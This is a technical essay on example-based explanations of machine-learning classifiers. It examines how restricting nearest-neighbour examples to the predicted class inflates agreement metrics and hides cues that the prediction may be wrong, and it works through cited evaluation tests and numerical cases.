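# Requiring explanatory examples to share the predicted label: what it does to the explanation

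## How examples are used to explain a classifier

Example-based explanation explains a machine-learning model's prediction by showing examples from its training data. If a model labels a photograph of a mole "melanoma", the explanation might be three training photographs that doctors labelled melanoma. Many methods apply a label filter, which limits the search to examples of the class the model predicted. The examples shown then have the predicted label even when the prediction is wrong. Some researchers want this because a similar example from another class can confuse the reader, but the filter also excludes examples that might have warned the reader of an error.

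### From an input to a label

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns from training examples, which are inputs whose class someone has already recorded as a label. For example, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2012 paper, describes a network trained on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, labeled by workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. For a new photograph, the network outputs a probability for each class, and its prediction is the class with the highest probability. That prediction was wrong for 37.5% of test photographs. Later networks make far fewer errors, but they still make some.

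A photograph enters this network as 150,528 numbers, three colour values for every pixel. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous one, and the 4,096 numbers in the last layer before the output are the photograph's embedding. We can treat an embedding as a point in 4,096-dimensional space and measure the distance between two photographs' embeddings. The output layer calculates the class probabilities from the embedding alone, so two photographs with almost identical embeddings receive almost identical probabilities.

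The usual measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between coordinates. If $h(x)$ stands for the embedding of an input $x$, the distance between two inputs is

$$d(x, x') = \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert_2 .$$

To look inside their model, the network's creators displayed, for each of five test photographs, the six training photographs with the nearest embeddings. The matches were generally not close pixel by pixel, and the dogs and elephants appeared in many different poses. A distance between raw pixels would have missed many of them. As Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) point out in their survey of the field, *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, such a distance would also have had little to do with the model, since the pixels are the same whichever network processes them.

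### Nearest-neighbour retrieval

The standard search is k-nearest-neighbour retrieval, where k is the number of examples to show. The input whose prediction needs explaining is the query.

1. Run every training example through the network once and store its embedding.
2. Run the query through the same network to get its embedding.
3. Measure the distance from the query's embedding to each stored one.
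4. Rank the training examples from the smallest distance to the largest.
5. Show the first k, usually with their labels.

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates and the query is at (3, 4). A training photograph labelled "cat" at (3, 5) is at distance 1, one labelled "dog" at (5, 4) is at distance 2, and another "dog" at (6, 8) is at distance 5. With k = 2, the reader sees the cat and the nearer dog, whichever class the model predicted for the query. Steps 3 and 4 do not use labels, but labels still affect the result indirectly. The network learned its embedding by training on them, so neighbours tend to come from the same class.

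A reader shown a similar case and its class can infer that the query probably belongs to that class too, as Hüllermeier (2020) explains in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*. This inference is only as good as the notion of similarity behind it. Some methods replace Euclidean distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Others weight the original input features by their importance to the network, or compare maps of how much each part of an input contributed to the prediction. Poché and colleagues find no agreement on which works best. They also caution that even the nearest example may be far away where training data are sparse, and that a person may misread the resemblance. For example, a reader shown two objects that are both red and round may settle on the colour when the model had used the shape.

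Explaining a classifier with examples comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that Roger Schank and his students at Yale began in the early 1980s. A case-based program solves a new problem by retrieving a similar old one and adapting its solution. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, date its use for explaining neural networks to 1999. That year a Korean group used a network to make predictions and a case-based system to supply the examples, and Rich Caruana and colleagues in Los Angeles proposed comparing patients by the hidden-layer activations of a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Keane and Kenny screened 1,102 papers and found 34 that described a true pairing of a neural network with a case-based system. Fewer than five of the papers they examined had adequately tested whether the cases helped users understand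 the model.

### Four labels

In discussions of these methods, "the label" can refer to any of four labels, which can all differ. A case from Keane and Kenny illustrates most of them. A network classifies a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the nearest training images are labelled 0 but look like sixes.

| Label | Whose it is | Where it comes from | In the digit case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted label | the query's | the model's output | 0 |
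| True label | the query's | the facts, which the user does not yet have | 6 |
| Training label | a training example's | the annotators' record, mistakes included | 0 |
| Model's prediction for the example | a training example's | running that example through the model | probably 0 |

The true label is unknown when the user needs the explanation, so methods that need a class use the predicted one. *NObSP* (2026), for example, ranks training samples by how similarly their features contribute to a given class, and in deployment that class is the model's prediction for the query. If the prediction is wrong, the search for examples uses the wrong class.

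The training label and the model's prediction for the same example are easier to mix up, since a well-trained model reproduces most of its training labels. They differ when an annotator made a mistake that the model did not learn, or when the model failed to fit a correctly labelled example. In the digit case, the reader cannot tell from the training label alone whether somebody drew an odd zero or an annotator mislabelled a six.

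Researchers who speak of neighbours "agreeing" with a prediction may mean either of the two. The method in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) weights each activation in the network by its connection to the predicted class, which tends to bring back examples that the model itself would put in that class. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) measures this kind of agreement directly. For a query $q$ with nearest neighbours $e_1, \dots, e_k$, it takes the share of neighbours that the model puts in the query's class,

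$$a_k(q) = \frac{\lvert \{\, i \le k : \hat{c}(e_i) = \hat{c}(q) \,\} \rvert}{k},$$

where $\hat{c}$ stands for the class that the model predicts. The score is the average of this share over all the test cases. Training labels appear nowhere in it, so a neighbour can count as agreeing although its annotator recorded something else. The paper treats a high score as preferable. That is reasonable for a distance meant to track the model's behaviour, but the score carries no information about whether the predictions are correct.

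### Kinds of example

Nearest neighbours are one of several kinds of explanatory example, which differ in how they relate to the predicted label. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a design framework for explaining AI to people without technical training, separates similar, typical and counterfactual examples. The survey by Poché and colleagues adds semi-factual and influential examples.

| Kind | What the search looks for | Model's prediction for it, against the query's |
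|---|---|---|
| Similar | the smallest distance to the query | same or different |
| Typical | a clear representative of the predicted class | same |
| Counterfactual | the smallest distance among examples with another prediction | different |
| Semi-factual | the greatest distance among examples with the same prediction | same |
| Influential | the largest effect on the trained model | same or different |

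A counterfactual example shows how little would have to change for the model to decide differently. If a model classifies a patient as diabetic, a counterfactual might be a patient with a similar record but lower blood sugar, whom the model classifies as healthy. A semi-factual example shows how much could change without altering the decision.

Examples can also be chosen for their influence on a prediction rather than their resemblance to the input. A training example's influence is how much the prediction would change if the example were deleted and the model retrained. Retraining a large model for each example takes too much compute, so most methods estimate influence from gradients, which describe how an example would push the model's parameters during training. An influential example may support the prediction or work against it. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based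 Explanations for Language Models*, choose to study explanations made of supporting examples, and they warn that a set picked for influence alone may support a different decision. Taking the top-ranked examples is also a weak strategy. Common selection methods often did worse than random selection on their measure, which scores how well the chosen examples' gradients can reconstruct the query's gradient.

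Jin and colleagues' definitions of typical and counterfactual examples specify what the prediction must be, but their similar examples share the query's features "regardless of their predictions". A method that requires similar examples to have the predicted label therefore adds a condition to this definition. Poché and colleagues support the condition. They call it a major issue that methods do not always check whether the model makes the same prediction for a retrieved example as for the query. They argue that a similar example ought to reassure the user about the decision and that a mismatch confuses. The same preference appears in evaluation, where the identical class test passes a method if its top-ranked example has the predicted label. Hüllermeier, however, finds mismatches useful because neighbours from a mixture of classes show the reader that the prediction is uncertain.

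Both positions are sensible, and they differ because they assume different readers. Reassurance is the right aim only if the decision deserves it.

### What an explanation is for

An engineer tracing a fault wants to know why the model made its decision, while a doctor about to act on that decision wants to know whether it is right. In *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, Gates and Leake make a related distinction between transparency, which is understanding how a system produced its answer, and justification, which is understanding why the answer is a good one. Justification does not fully meet the doctor's need, because it starts from the answer and offers reasons for it, and someone checking the answer must also be able to find reasons against it.

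Researchers disagree about whether similar examples can serve the engineer at all. Dodge (2022), in *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, argues that they are sound explanations only when the classifier itself works by nearest neighbours or something close to it. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) describes such a classifier, which diagnoses Covid from the five most similar earlier patients. A table of those five, with their real classes and distances, lists the cases that produced the diagnosis. A neural network does not look up earlier cases when it classifies a new one, so Dodge holds that presenting neighbours as the reasons for its output attributes to it a procedure it does not follow.

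Leake (2022), in *Case-Based Explanation*, replies that much depends on how the search ranks examples. If it uses the same factors as the model, the examples reveal something about the model's process. If it uses an unrelated measure, they can support trust in a particular answer but not in the system, and even trust in an answer requires a domain where similar problems have similar solutions. Car accidents do not meet this requirement, since two drivers with the same record may have quite different numbers of accidents in a year. Leake's reply seems right but incomplete. The embedding is a stage of the network's computation, so neighbours in that space show which training examples the network represents in nearly the same way as the query, but not that those examples caused the prediction.

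An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible to the extent that it convinces the reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that a plausible explanation is convincing support for the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a judge who reads a model's forecast of reoffending and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

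An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust the punctuation and their decisions improve, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. For the same reason, they would exclude both human opinion and correct labels from any test of faithfulness. A method has to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones, and a test based on correct answers rewards explanations for matching what the model should have done. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different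 aspects of faithfulness.

The explanation's effect on the decision is what matters to the doctor. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) sorts the possibilities by whether the prediction was correct and whether the person accepted it. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong prediction, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. Reliance is appropriate when the person accepts correct predictions and corrects wrong ones. An explanation that made people more willing to accept every prediction would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. If the model were usually right, the average accuracy of decisions could rise, so researchers have to count the two kinds of error separately to notice the harm.

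## Restricting the search to the predicted class

A label filter is a small, common change to nearest-neighbour retrieval. According to *PCNN* (2023), a paper on distinguishing very similar categories such as bird species, earlier methods often show neighbours only from the top predicted class.

### The algorithm

1. Run the query through the model and record the predicted label.
2. Discard every training example whose training label differs from the predicted label.
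3. Measure the distance from the query's embedding to the embedding of each remaining example.
4. Rank the remaining examples from the smallest distance to the largest.
5. Show the first k.

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, state the rule for a single example and call this use of examples "justification". In symbols, the example shown for a query $x$ is

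$$\pi(x) = \mathrm{NN}\bigl(x,\; h,\; D_{\hat{c}(x)}\bigr), \qquad D_{\hat{c}(x)} = \{(x', y') \in D : y' = \hat{c}(x)\}.$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $y'$ is the training label of the example $x'$, and $\hat{c}(x)$ is the predicted label of the query $x$. The subset $D_{\hat{c}(x)}$ contains the training examples whose label matches the predicted label, and NN returns the one whose embedding $h$ is nearest to the query's. Liu and colleagues take the embedding from the last layer before the output, which worked best in their preliminary experiments.

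The formula does not use the true label. Every example shown has the predicted label, whether or not the prediction is right, so label agreement is always 100%. This would hold even for a model that chose its labels at random, as long as each class had at least k training examples. The matching labels are therefore not evidence for the prediction, though a reader may count three of them as three pieces of support. Only the examples' similarity to the query can vary, and printing the distances helps little because the reader has no distance to another class to compare them with.

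The developer has to filter by class before selecting the top k examples. If they rank all the training data, take the top three and then delete the other classes, fewer than three examples may remain. An alert reader could infer from the missing examples that some closer ones had a different label.

### Filtering by training label, by prediction, or by both

The algorithm above checks the training label. A developer could instead run each training example through the model and keep those that receive the same prediction as the query, which is the match Poché and colleagues want methods to check. A stricter version requires both the example's label and its prediction to match the query's prediction.

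| Filter | Keeps a training example $(x', y')$ if |
|---|---|
| By training label | $y' = \hat{c}(x)$ |
| By the model's prediction | $\hat{c}(x') = \hat{c}(x)$ |
| By both | $y' = \hat{c}(x)$ and $\hat{c}(x') = \hat{c}(x)$ |

An invented case shows how they differ. The model predicts class A for a query whose true label is B. Six training examples lie nearby, and the model's prediction for one of them, b2, differs from its annotated label.

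| Example | Distance from the query | Training label | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | 0.9 | B | B |
| b2 | 1.0 | B | A |
| a1 | 1.3 | A | A |
| b3 | 1.4 | B | B |
| a2 | 1.6 | A | A |
| a3 | 2.1 | A | A |

With k = 3, the four possible searches return the following.

| Search | Examples shown | Their training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | b1, b2, a1 | B, B, A |
| By training label | a1, a2, a3 | A, A, A |
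| By the model's prediction | b2, a1, a2 | B, A, A |
| By both | a1, a2, a3 | A, A, A |

Filtering by training label removes the two examples closest to the query, b1 and b2. Filtering by prediction removes only b1, and if the explanation shows training labels, the reader sees that the closest remaining example, b2, is labelled B. Either an annotator mislabelled b2, or the model has already mistaken a B much like this query for an A and may be repeating the error. Either is a reason to look again. If the explanation shows the model's predictions instead, or no labels at all, b2 looks like another example of A and the reader gets no warning.

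The training-label filter and the double filter return the same examples here only because the model classifies every nearby example labelled A correctly. Suppose an annotator had labelled another example, at distance 1.1, as A, but the model classified it as B. The training-label filter would show this example first, as support for a prediction of A. The double filter would exclude it because the model does not predict A for it.

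Filtering by training label and filtering by the model's prediction give different results only for training examples that the model gets wrong. *RelatIF* (2020), a paper on ranking training examples by influence, reports such examples from a text classifier that predicts languages. A standard influence score selected training examples labelled Russian, all of which the model classified as Japanese. A filter by training label would admit them as examples of Russian, and a filter by prediction only as examples of Japanese.

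A looser condition requires only that the majority of the examples shown have the predicted label. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) considers models that predict by a vote among the n nearest training examples. If the screen has room for only m of them, the m nearest may have a different majority from the full n, and the explanation then seems to contradict the prediction. The paper suggests that it may be more intuitive to show neighbours whose majority label matches the prediction. A majority condition still allows some examples with other labels. In the six-example case, the closest group of three with a majority of A is b1, a1 and a2, so the reader would still see the nearest B.

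### Ranking within the class

Filtering by class can still leave thousands of examples to choose from. They are usually ranked by how close their embeddings are to the input's, but two inputs with similar embeddings may not look alike to a person. Liu and colleagues show this with a network that separates butterflies from moths accurately but whose nearest neighbour for a test photograph looks quite different from it. A second model trained to imitate human judgments of similarity would find a match that looks more similar. Liu and colleagues object that this would turn justification into persuasion, since the example would come from a space that the classifier never used.

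Their objection is sound, but it applies only to the ranking. Ranking by the classifier's own embedding does not bring back the examples that the filter removed.

### Twin systems

In *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, Keane and Kenny (2019) use the term "twin system" for a neural network paired with a case-based explainer, usually a nearest-neighbour search. The two are separate modules that share a dataset and are connected by feature weights taken from the network. If the network predicts house prices mostly from location, the search should also give location the most weight when it looks for a comparable house. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* later widened the definition to let the search use other information about the network, such as where its predictions change, and return counterfactual or semi-factual examples.

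The best-known way of transferring the weights is COLE, short for Contributions Oriented Local Explanations, which *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (2019) introduced. It compares inputs by how much each feature contributed to the prediction. In a network with one output layer after the embedding, the contribution of coordinate $i$ is

$$c_i(x) = h_i(x)\, w_{i,\hat{c}(x)},$$

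where $w_{i,\hat{c}(x)}$ is the weight that connects the coordinate to the predicted class. The version called COLE-HP uses this product, and HP stands for Hadamard product, the multiplication of two vectors element by element. For networks with more layers after the embedding, other techniques estimate the contributions by working backwards from the output.

Each training example gets the weights of its own predicted class, and this greatly affects the ranking. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, and the output layer scores class A as 3 times the first coordinate and class B as 4 times the second. The model predicts the class with the higher score.

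| Input | Embedding | Scores (A, B) | Prediction | Contributions | Embedding distance from the query | Contribution distance from the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (2, 1) | 6, 4 | A | (6, 0) | – | – |
| First training example | (2, 2) | 6, 8 | B | (0, 8) | 1 | 10 |
| Second training example | (4, 1) | 12, 4 | A | (12, 0) | 2 | 6 |

The example that the model classifies as B is nearer by embedding, but the one it classifies as A is nearer by contributions. COLE does not discard examples from other classes, but it acts as a soft filter on the model's prediction, because a different prediction means different weights and usually a large distance.

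The distance can be large even when the model barely distinguishes two inputs. With the same weights, inputs at (2, 1.49) and (2, 1.51) are 0.02 apart and have almost the same scores, but their contributions are (6, 0) and (0, 6.04), about 8.5 apart, because the inputs fall on different sides of the decision boundary. Keane and Kenny argue that the network's classification of a handwritten 6 as a 0 was a reasonable error, since it had learned from zeros that look like sixes. For the same reason as in the numerical example, however, we can learn little from the retrieved zeros about whether ordinary sixes were also close. The contributions of a correctly classified six would have been calculated with the weights for 6, so it could have ranked low despite having a very similar embedding.

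The 2019 paper that introduced COLE measured how often the network and the nearest-neighbour search predicted the same class. On seven tabular datasets, average agreement was 0.911 without weighting and 0.990 with the best version of COLE. On five image tests, it rose from 0.849 to 0.996. Agreement was perfect on the three tabular datasets with more than two classes and between 0.967 and 0.991 on the four with two. The paper suggests that the extra output weights help separate the classes. That fits the arithmetic above, because the two-class networks had a single output, so every input used the same weights and the jump at the boundary could not occur.

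The researchers computed these scores after temporarily removing every training example that the network misclassified, so the remaining training labels all matched the network's predictions. All three filters would then return the same examples, and a case like b2 could not arise. When the researchers left the misclassified examples in, agreement fell, although the ranking of the methods hardly changed. The scores are good evidence that COLE follows the network's decisions, but the removed examples were the ones most likely to expose an error.

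Later work adds an explicit restriction to the predicted class. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, describe COLE-HP as taking candidates from that class and ranking them by the Hadamard product. Their own method also takes candidates from that class but ranks them by how typical they are.

### Choosing a borderline example of the same class

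A more distant example can be more convincing than the nearest one. To persuade a man that he has drunk too much to drive, we might cite someone of the same weight who ate the same meal, drank less and was still over the limit. *KLEOR* (Cummins and Bridge, 2006) uses this reasoning to choose semi-factual examples for case-based classifiers. Its ideal example has the predicted label and lies between the query and the boundary with the other class.

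An earlier method from 2004 looked for such examples with a score that builds in the label filter. For a query $x$ and a candidate $x'$ with label $y'$,

$$\mathrm{Exp}(x', x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y' \neq \hat{c}(x), \\[4pt] \dfrac{\sum_a w_a\, u_a(x', x)}{\sum_a w_a} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The term $u_a$ measures how useful the candidate is as an explanation on attribute $a$, such as the amount drunk, and $w_a$ is the attribute's weight. An expert preferred the resulting example to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine cases. However, someone must define $u_a$ by hand for every attribute and every class.

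Cummins and Bridge avoid that work by using the other class as a guide. They call the closest case with the predicted label the nearest hit, and the closest case with a different label the nearest miss. They then use three rules to choose among the cases with the predicted label.

| Rule | Case shown |
|---|---|
| Sim-Miss | the one closest to the nearest miss |
| Global-Sim | the one closest to the nearest miss, among those closer to the query than the nearest miss is |
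| Attr-Sim | the one with the most attributes closer to the query's than the nearest miss's are, with ties going to the case closest to the nearest miss |

Sim-Miss can fail when a class occupies an irregular region, because the case closest to the nearest miss may be far from the query. Global-Sim adds its condition to prevent this, and Attr-Sim applies a similar condition to each attribute so that one extreme value cannot outweigh the rest. To make sure the nearest miss lies across the boundary, the rules in practice use one that is farther from the nearest hit than the query is. If a rule finds no suitable case, the system shows the nearest hit.

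We can apply two of these rules to the six examples. The nearest miss is b1, at 0.9 from the query. Suppose its distances from a1, a2 and a3 are 1.5, 1.1 and 2.0. Then b1 is farther from a1 than the query is, so it qualifies as lying across the boundary. Sim-Miss shows a2, although a1 is closer to the query. Global-Sim looks for an example of A within 0.9 of the query, finds none and falls back on a1. The failed search means that the closest training example has a different label, which is a useful warning, but the reader sees only a1.

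Cummins and Bridge tested the rules on 127 people whom researchers had breathalysed in Dublin pubs. The records gave each person's weight, sex, last meal, units of alcohol and time spent drinking. Across 4,200 queries, Sim-Miss fell back on the nearest hit 20% of the time, Attr-Sim 24% and Global-Sim 41%. Thirty staff and students compared pairs of explanations and chose the more convincing. They chose Sim-Miss 27 times and the 2004 method twice, with one tie. When they compared Sim-Miss with Attr-Sim, they chose each 14 times.

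All the queries in that comparison had correct predictions, so it shows that people find borderline examples convincing when the classifier is right, but not whether they would be just as convinced when it is wrong. They might be, because *"Even if" Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023) reviews psychological research in which semi-factuals discouraged people from questioning an outcome. Cummins and Bridge's rules also search at the edge of a class, where, as they point out, mislabelled cases tend to lie.

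In *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, Aryal and Keane (2024) compared eight semi-factual methods on seven datasets and concluded that the best results do not depend on guidance from a counterfactual. One of the methods looks in the query's class for the case that shares most of the query's features but differs as much as possible on one of the others. A search restricted to the query's class can therefore return either the nearest member or a very distant one.

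Cummins and Bridge recognised that an explanation of this kind can hide a close decision. In their example, a classifier weights the votes of three neighbours by similarity. Two neighbours with a similarity of 0.4 each were over the limit and one with a similarity of 0.75 was under it, so the classifier predicts "over" by 0.80 to 0.75. Cummins and Bridge consider an explanation that conceals this uncertainty misleading and, in some domains, possibly dangerous. A label filter would conceal it by removing the "under" case, which is the most similar of the three.

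## Testing whether the nearest example carries the predicted label

A label filter allows only examples that have the predicted label. Without the filter, researchers can count how often the top-ranked example has that label. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, use this count to test relevance metrics, the scores used to rank training examples for a query. They consider a matching label a minimum requirement and advise against explaining predictions with metrics that often fail it.

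### The case for requiring agreement

An explanation by similar examples has the form "this image is a cat because similar training images were cats". If the most similar training image was a dog, the explanation becomes "this image is a cat because a similar image was a dog", which Hanawa and colleagues regard as nonsense. They expect a reader who meets an illogical explanation to assume that the model has made an error, even when its prediction is accurate, and eventually to ignore the model. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make errors, a bias known as algorithm aversion.

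This worry is reasonable for a model that is usually right, but the same doubt helps when the prediction is wrong. Hanawa and colleagues tested metrics, not people, so their experiments don't show how often readers react this way, or whether they do so more often when the model is right.

When a network predicts "cat" and the nearest example is a dog, the example seems absurd only to readers who take it as the reason for the prediction. Other readers can take it as a sign that the network represents the image much like at least one dog, which is worth knowing before they accept the label.

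### Three tests

A relevance metric $R$ takes two labelled inputs and returns a score. For the query, whose true label is unknown, the label is the predicted one. The top example is therefore

$$(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) = \arg\max_{(x', y') \in D} R\bigl((x, \hat{c}(x)),\, (x', y')\bigr).$$

The metric passes the identical class test on this query if $\bar{y} = \hat{c}(x)$, that is, if the top example's training label is the predicted label. Its success rate is the share of queries on which it passes.

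The identical subclass test is stricter because it requires the top example to come from the query's own subclass. If a model sorts images into animals and vehicles, a frog has the right label to support calling a cat an animal, but it makes a poor explanation. Some readers might accept the frog because both animals have eyes, but Hanawa and colleagues argue that a designer cannot count on every reader to group animals in the same way. To run the test, they randomly merge a dataset's classes into two large ones, train a model on the two new labels and keep the original classes as hidden subclasses. Merging at random prevents a metric from gaining an advantage by happening to suit a particular taxonomy. A preliminary experiment confirmed that the models still captured the hidden subclasses.

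This test can use only queries that the model classifies correctly, because a misclassified cat has the predicted label "vehicle", and no vehicle belongs to the subclass "cat".

The model randomization test comes from a 2018 paper by Julius Adebayo and colleagues on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a prediction. Hanawa and colleagues adapt it to training examples in three steps:

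1. Rank all the training examples for a query using the trained model.
2. Rank them again using an untrained model with random parameters.
3. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical and close to 0 if the two are unrelated.

A correlation of 1 means that the metric does not depend on the model, so its examples cannot reflect how the model reached its prediction. Hanawa and colleagues use this test to assess faithfulness and the two label tests to assess plausibility. They consider a metric unsuitable if it fails any of the three, but they do not treat passing as sufficient, and they acknowledge that the tests cover only limited aspects of faithfulness and plausibility.

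### Results

The researchers compared 14 metrics. Nine pair one of three ways of comparing vectors (Euclidean distance, cosine similarity or the dot product) with one of three kinds of vector (the raw input, the last hidden layer or all the hidden layers together). The other five compare gradients. Of the six datasets, two contained images (MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR10's small photographs), two contained text and two contained tabular data. The models were logistic regression and deep neural networks. For each test, the researchers trained a model on part of the training data and scored every metric on 500 randomly drawn test inputs, then repeated this process for a total of 10 runs.

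The average success rates for 11 of the metrics were as follows.

| Metric | Model randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw input | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Cosine, raw input | failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Euclidean distance, last layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, last layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
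| Dot product, last layer | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence functions | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence functions | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Fisher kernel | passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| Gradient dot product | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Gradient cosine was the only metric that did well on all three tests, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. Its results on the class test varied very little (a standard deviation of 0.009, against 0.270 for influence functions). However, its formula includes the predicted label, which helps it find examples of that class.

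Influence functions estimate the effect of deleting a training example. They are the most direct attempt in the table to identify the data behind a prediction, yet their top example had the predicted label only 37% of the time. This is a good reason not to present that example as a similar case, but it may still have influenced the prediction.

Cosine similarity between raw inputs, which doesn't use the model, selected an example with the predicted label 67% of the time. Similar inputs often belong to the same class, and a good model usually predicts that class. This may also explain much of the agreement between other metrics and the prediction. On the subclass test, Euclidean distance between raw inputs scored slightly higher than Euclidean distance between last-layer embeddings, though the difference is small compared with the variation between experiments.

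Some metrics did well on plausibility or faithfulness but not both. Influence functions passed the randomization test but did badly on the label tests, while cosine similarity over all hidden layers did well on the label tests but failed randomization. Some of the metrics that failed randomization had low correlations on most datasets but exceeded 0.7 on MNIST and on Vehicle, one of the tabular sets. A developer who ran the test on a single dataset could easily have passed them.

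### When the prediction is wrong

The class test compares the top example with the predicted label, so on a misclassified query a metric passes by retrieving an example from the wrong class. If $a$ is the model's accuracy on the queries, the overall success rate is

$$s = a\, p_{\text{right}} + (1 - a)\, p_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $p_{\text{right}}$ and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ are the success rates on correctly and incorrectly classified queries. The formula treats a pass on a wrong prediction as just as valuable as a pass on a right one.

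Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 queries correctly. A metric that always retrieves an example with the predicted label scores 1.0. A metric that always retrieves an example with the true label scores 0.9, because its example doesn't match the prediction on the 100 misclassified queries. Those mismatches lower its score, even though they occur only when the model is wrong and would alert the reader to every error.

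No real metric could do this reliably, because nobody knows the true label when the model makes the prediction. Still, the example shows that a failure can be a confusing mismatch on a correct prediction or a useful warning on a wrong one. Last-layer cosine failed on 11% of queries, and we cannot tell from its average success rate how many of those failures were of each kind.

Gradient cosine returned a top example with a label other than the predicted one for only 0.4% of queries. If the models had misclassified 10% of queries, at least 96% of those errors would have come with a top example from the same wrong class. A metric that does better on this test can therefore expose fewer errors through its top example.

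Hanawa and colleagues could have limited the class test to correct predictions, as they did with the subclass test. The predicted and true labels would then be the same, and the cat-and-dog argument would apply without giving credit for wrong-class examples. The argument for including errors is that an explanation should account for the prediction the model made. Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that correct labels should not be used in a test of faithfulness supports this, but the rule concerns faithfulness, whereas the class test is about what convinces a reader. Reporting $p_{\text{right}}$ and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ separately would serve both purposes.

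### A filter passes with any ranking

A label filter guarantees agreement, so applying it would make every metric in the table score exactly 1 on the class test. This includes influence functions, which scored 0.372 without a filter, and Euclidean distance between raw inputs, which scored 0.615. Drawing an example at random from the predicted class would also score 1.

Filtering cannot lower the score on the subclass test, but it does not guarantee a pass. The test uses correct predictions, so an unfiltered top example from the query's subclass also has the predicted label, and the filter leaves it at the top. Filtered raw-input distance would therefore score at least 0.644 on the same queries. After filtering, the score depends on the ranking within the class. If a class has five subclasses of equal size, a random draw from it would pass about one time in five. The subclass test, unlike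 the class test, can therefore still distinguish a good ranking from a poor one.

The randomization test needs more care. Distance between raw pixels fails it because the training examples come out in the same order for any model. With a label filter, though, the displayed examples may change completely. If the trained network classifies a photograph as a cat and the untrained network classifies it as a truck, the reader sees cats for the first network and trucks for the second. Someone who compared only the two displays would conclude that the explanation depends heavily on the model.

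The filtered explanation does depend on the model, but only through the predicted label. To test the ranking itself, we would have to keep the label fixed at "cat" while randomizing the network. Pixel distance would then rank the cats in the same order before and after randomization, with a correlation of 1. A filtered explanation can achieve perfect agreement while using only the model's predicted label, which the reader already has, so this agreement is not evidence of faithfulness.

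Agreement in an unfiltered search is more informative, provided the metric does not receive the predicted label. When last-layer cosine retrieves a training example of the predicted class, the query's embedding points in nearly the same direction as that example's. The search can also retrieve an example from another class, as it did for 11% of queries.

### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two formal measures of faithfulness that don't use the true label. They treat an explanation as a property of the input that should be enough to predict the model's output. Suppose a model names the habitat in a photograph, and the explanation for "savannah" is "contains a zebra". Consistency requires that all photographs given this explanation receive the same prediction. Sufficiency requires that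 every photograph containing a zebra be classified as savannah, including those given a different explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree".

Let $e(x)$ be the explanation for $x$, let $\mu$ be the distribution of inputs that the system meets in use, and let $A(x', \pi)$ mean that the explanation $\pi$ applies to $x'$. The two measures for a single input are

$$m^c(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\bigl(\hat{c}(x') = \hat{c}(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\bigr),$$

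$$m^s(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\bigl(\hat{c}(x') = \hat{c}(x) \mid A(x', e(x))\bigr).$$

The first is local consistency and the second local sufficiency. Averaging each over all inputs gives the score for the whole system.

Average consistency can also be interpreted as the share of correct guesses in a game. The player sees only the explanation and guesses the model's prediction, choosing each label as often as it occurs with that explanation.

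When the explanation is a single nearest neighbour, $e(x)$ is the retrieved training example. Suppose an unfiltered search returns the same example, b1, for ten equally common inputs, and the model predicts B for seven of them and A for three. Local consistency is 0.7 for the inputs predicted B and 0.3 for those predicted A, so the average is $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$. A player who always guessed B would do better, with 70% correct. Both figures are below 1 because b1 does not fully determine the prediction.

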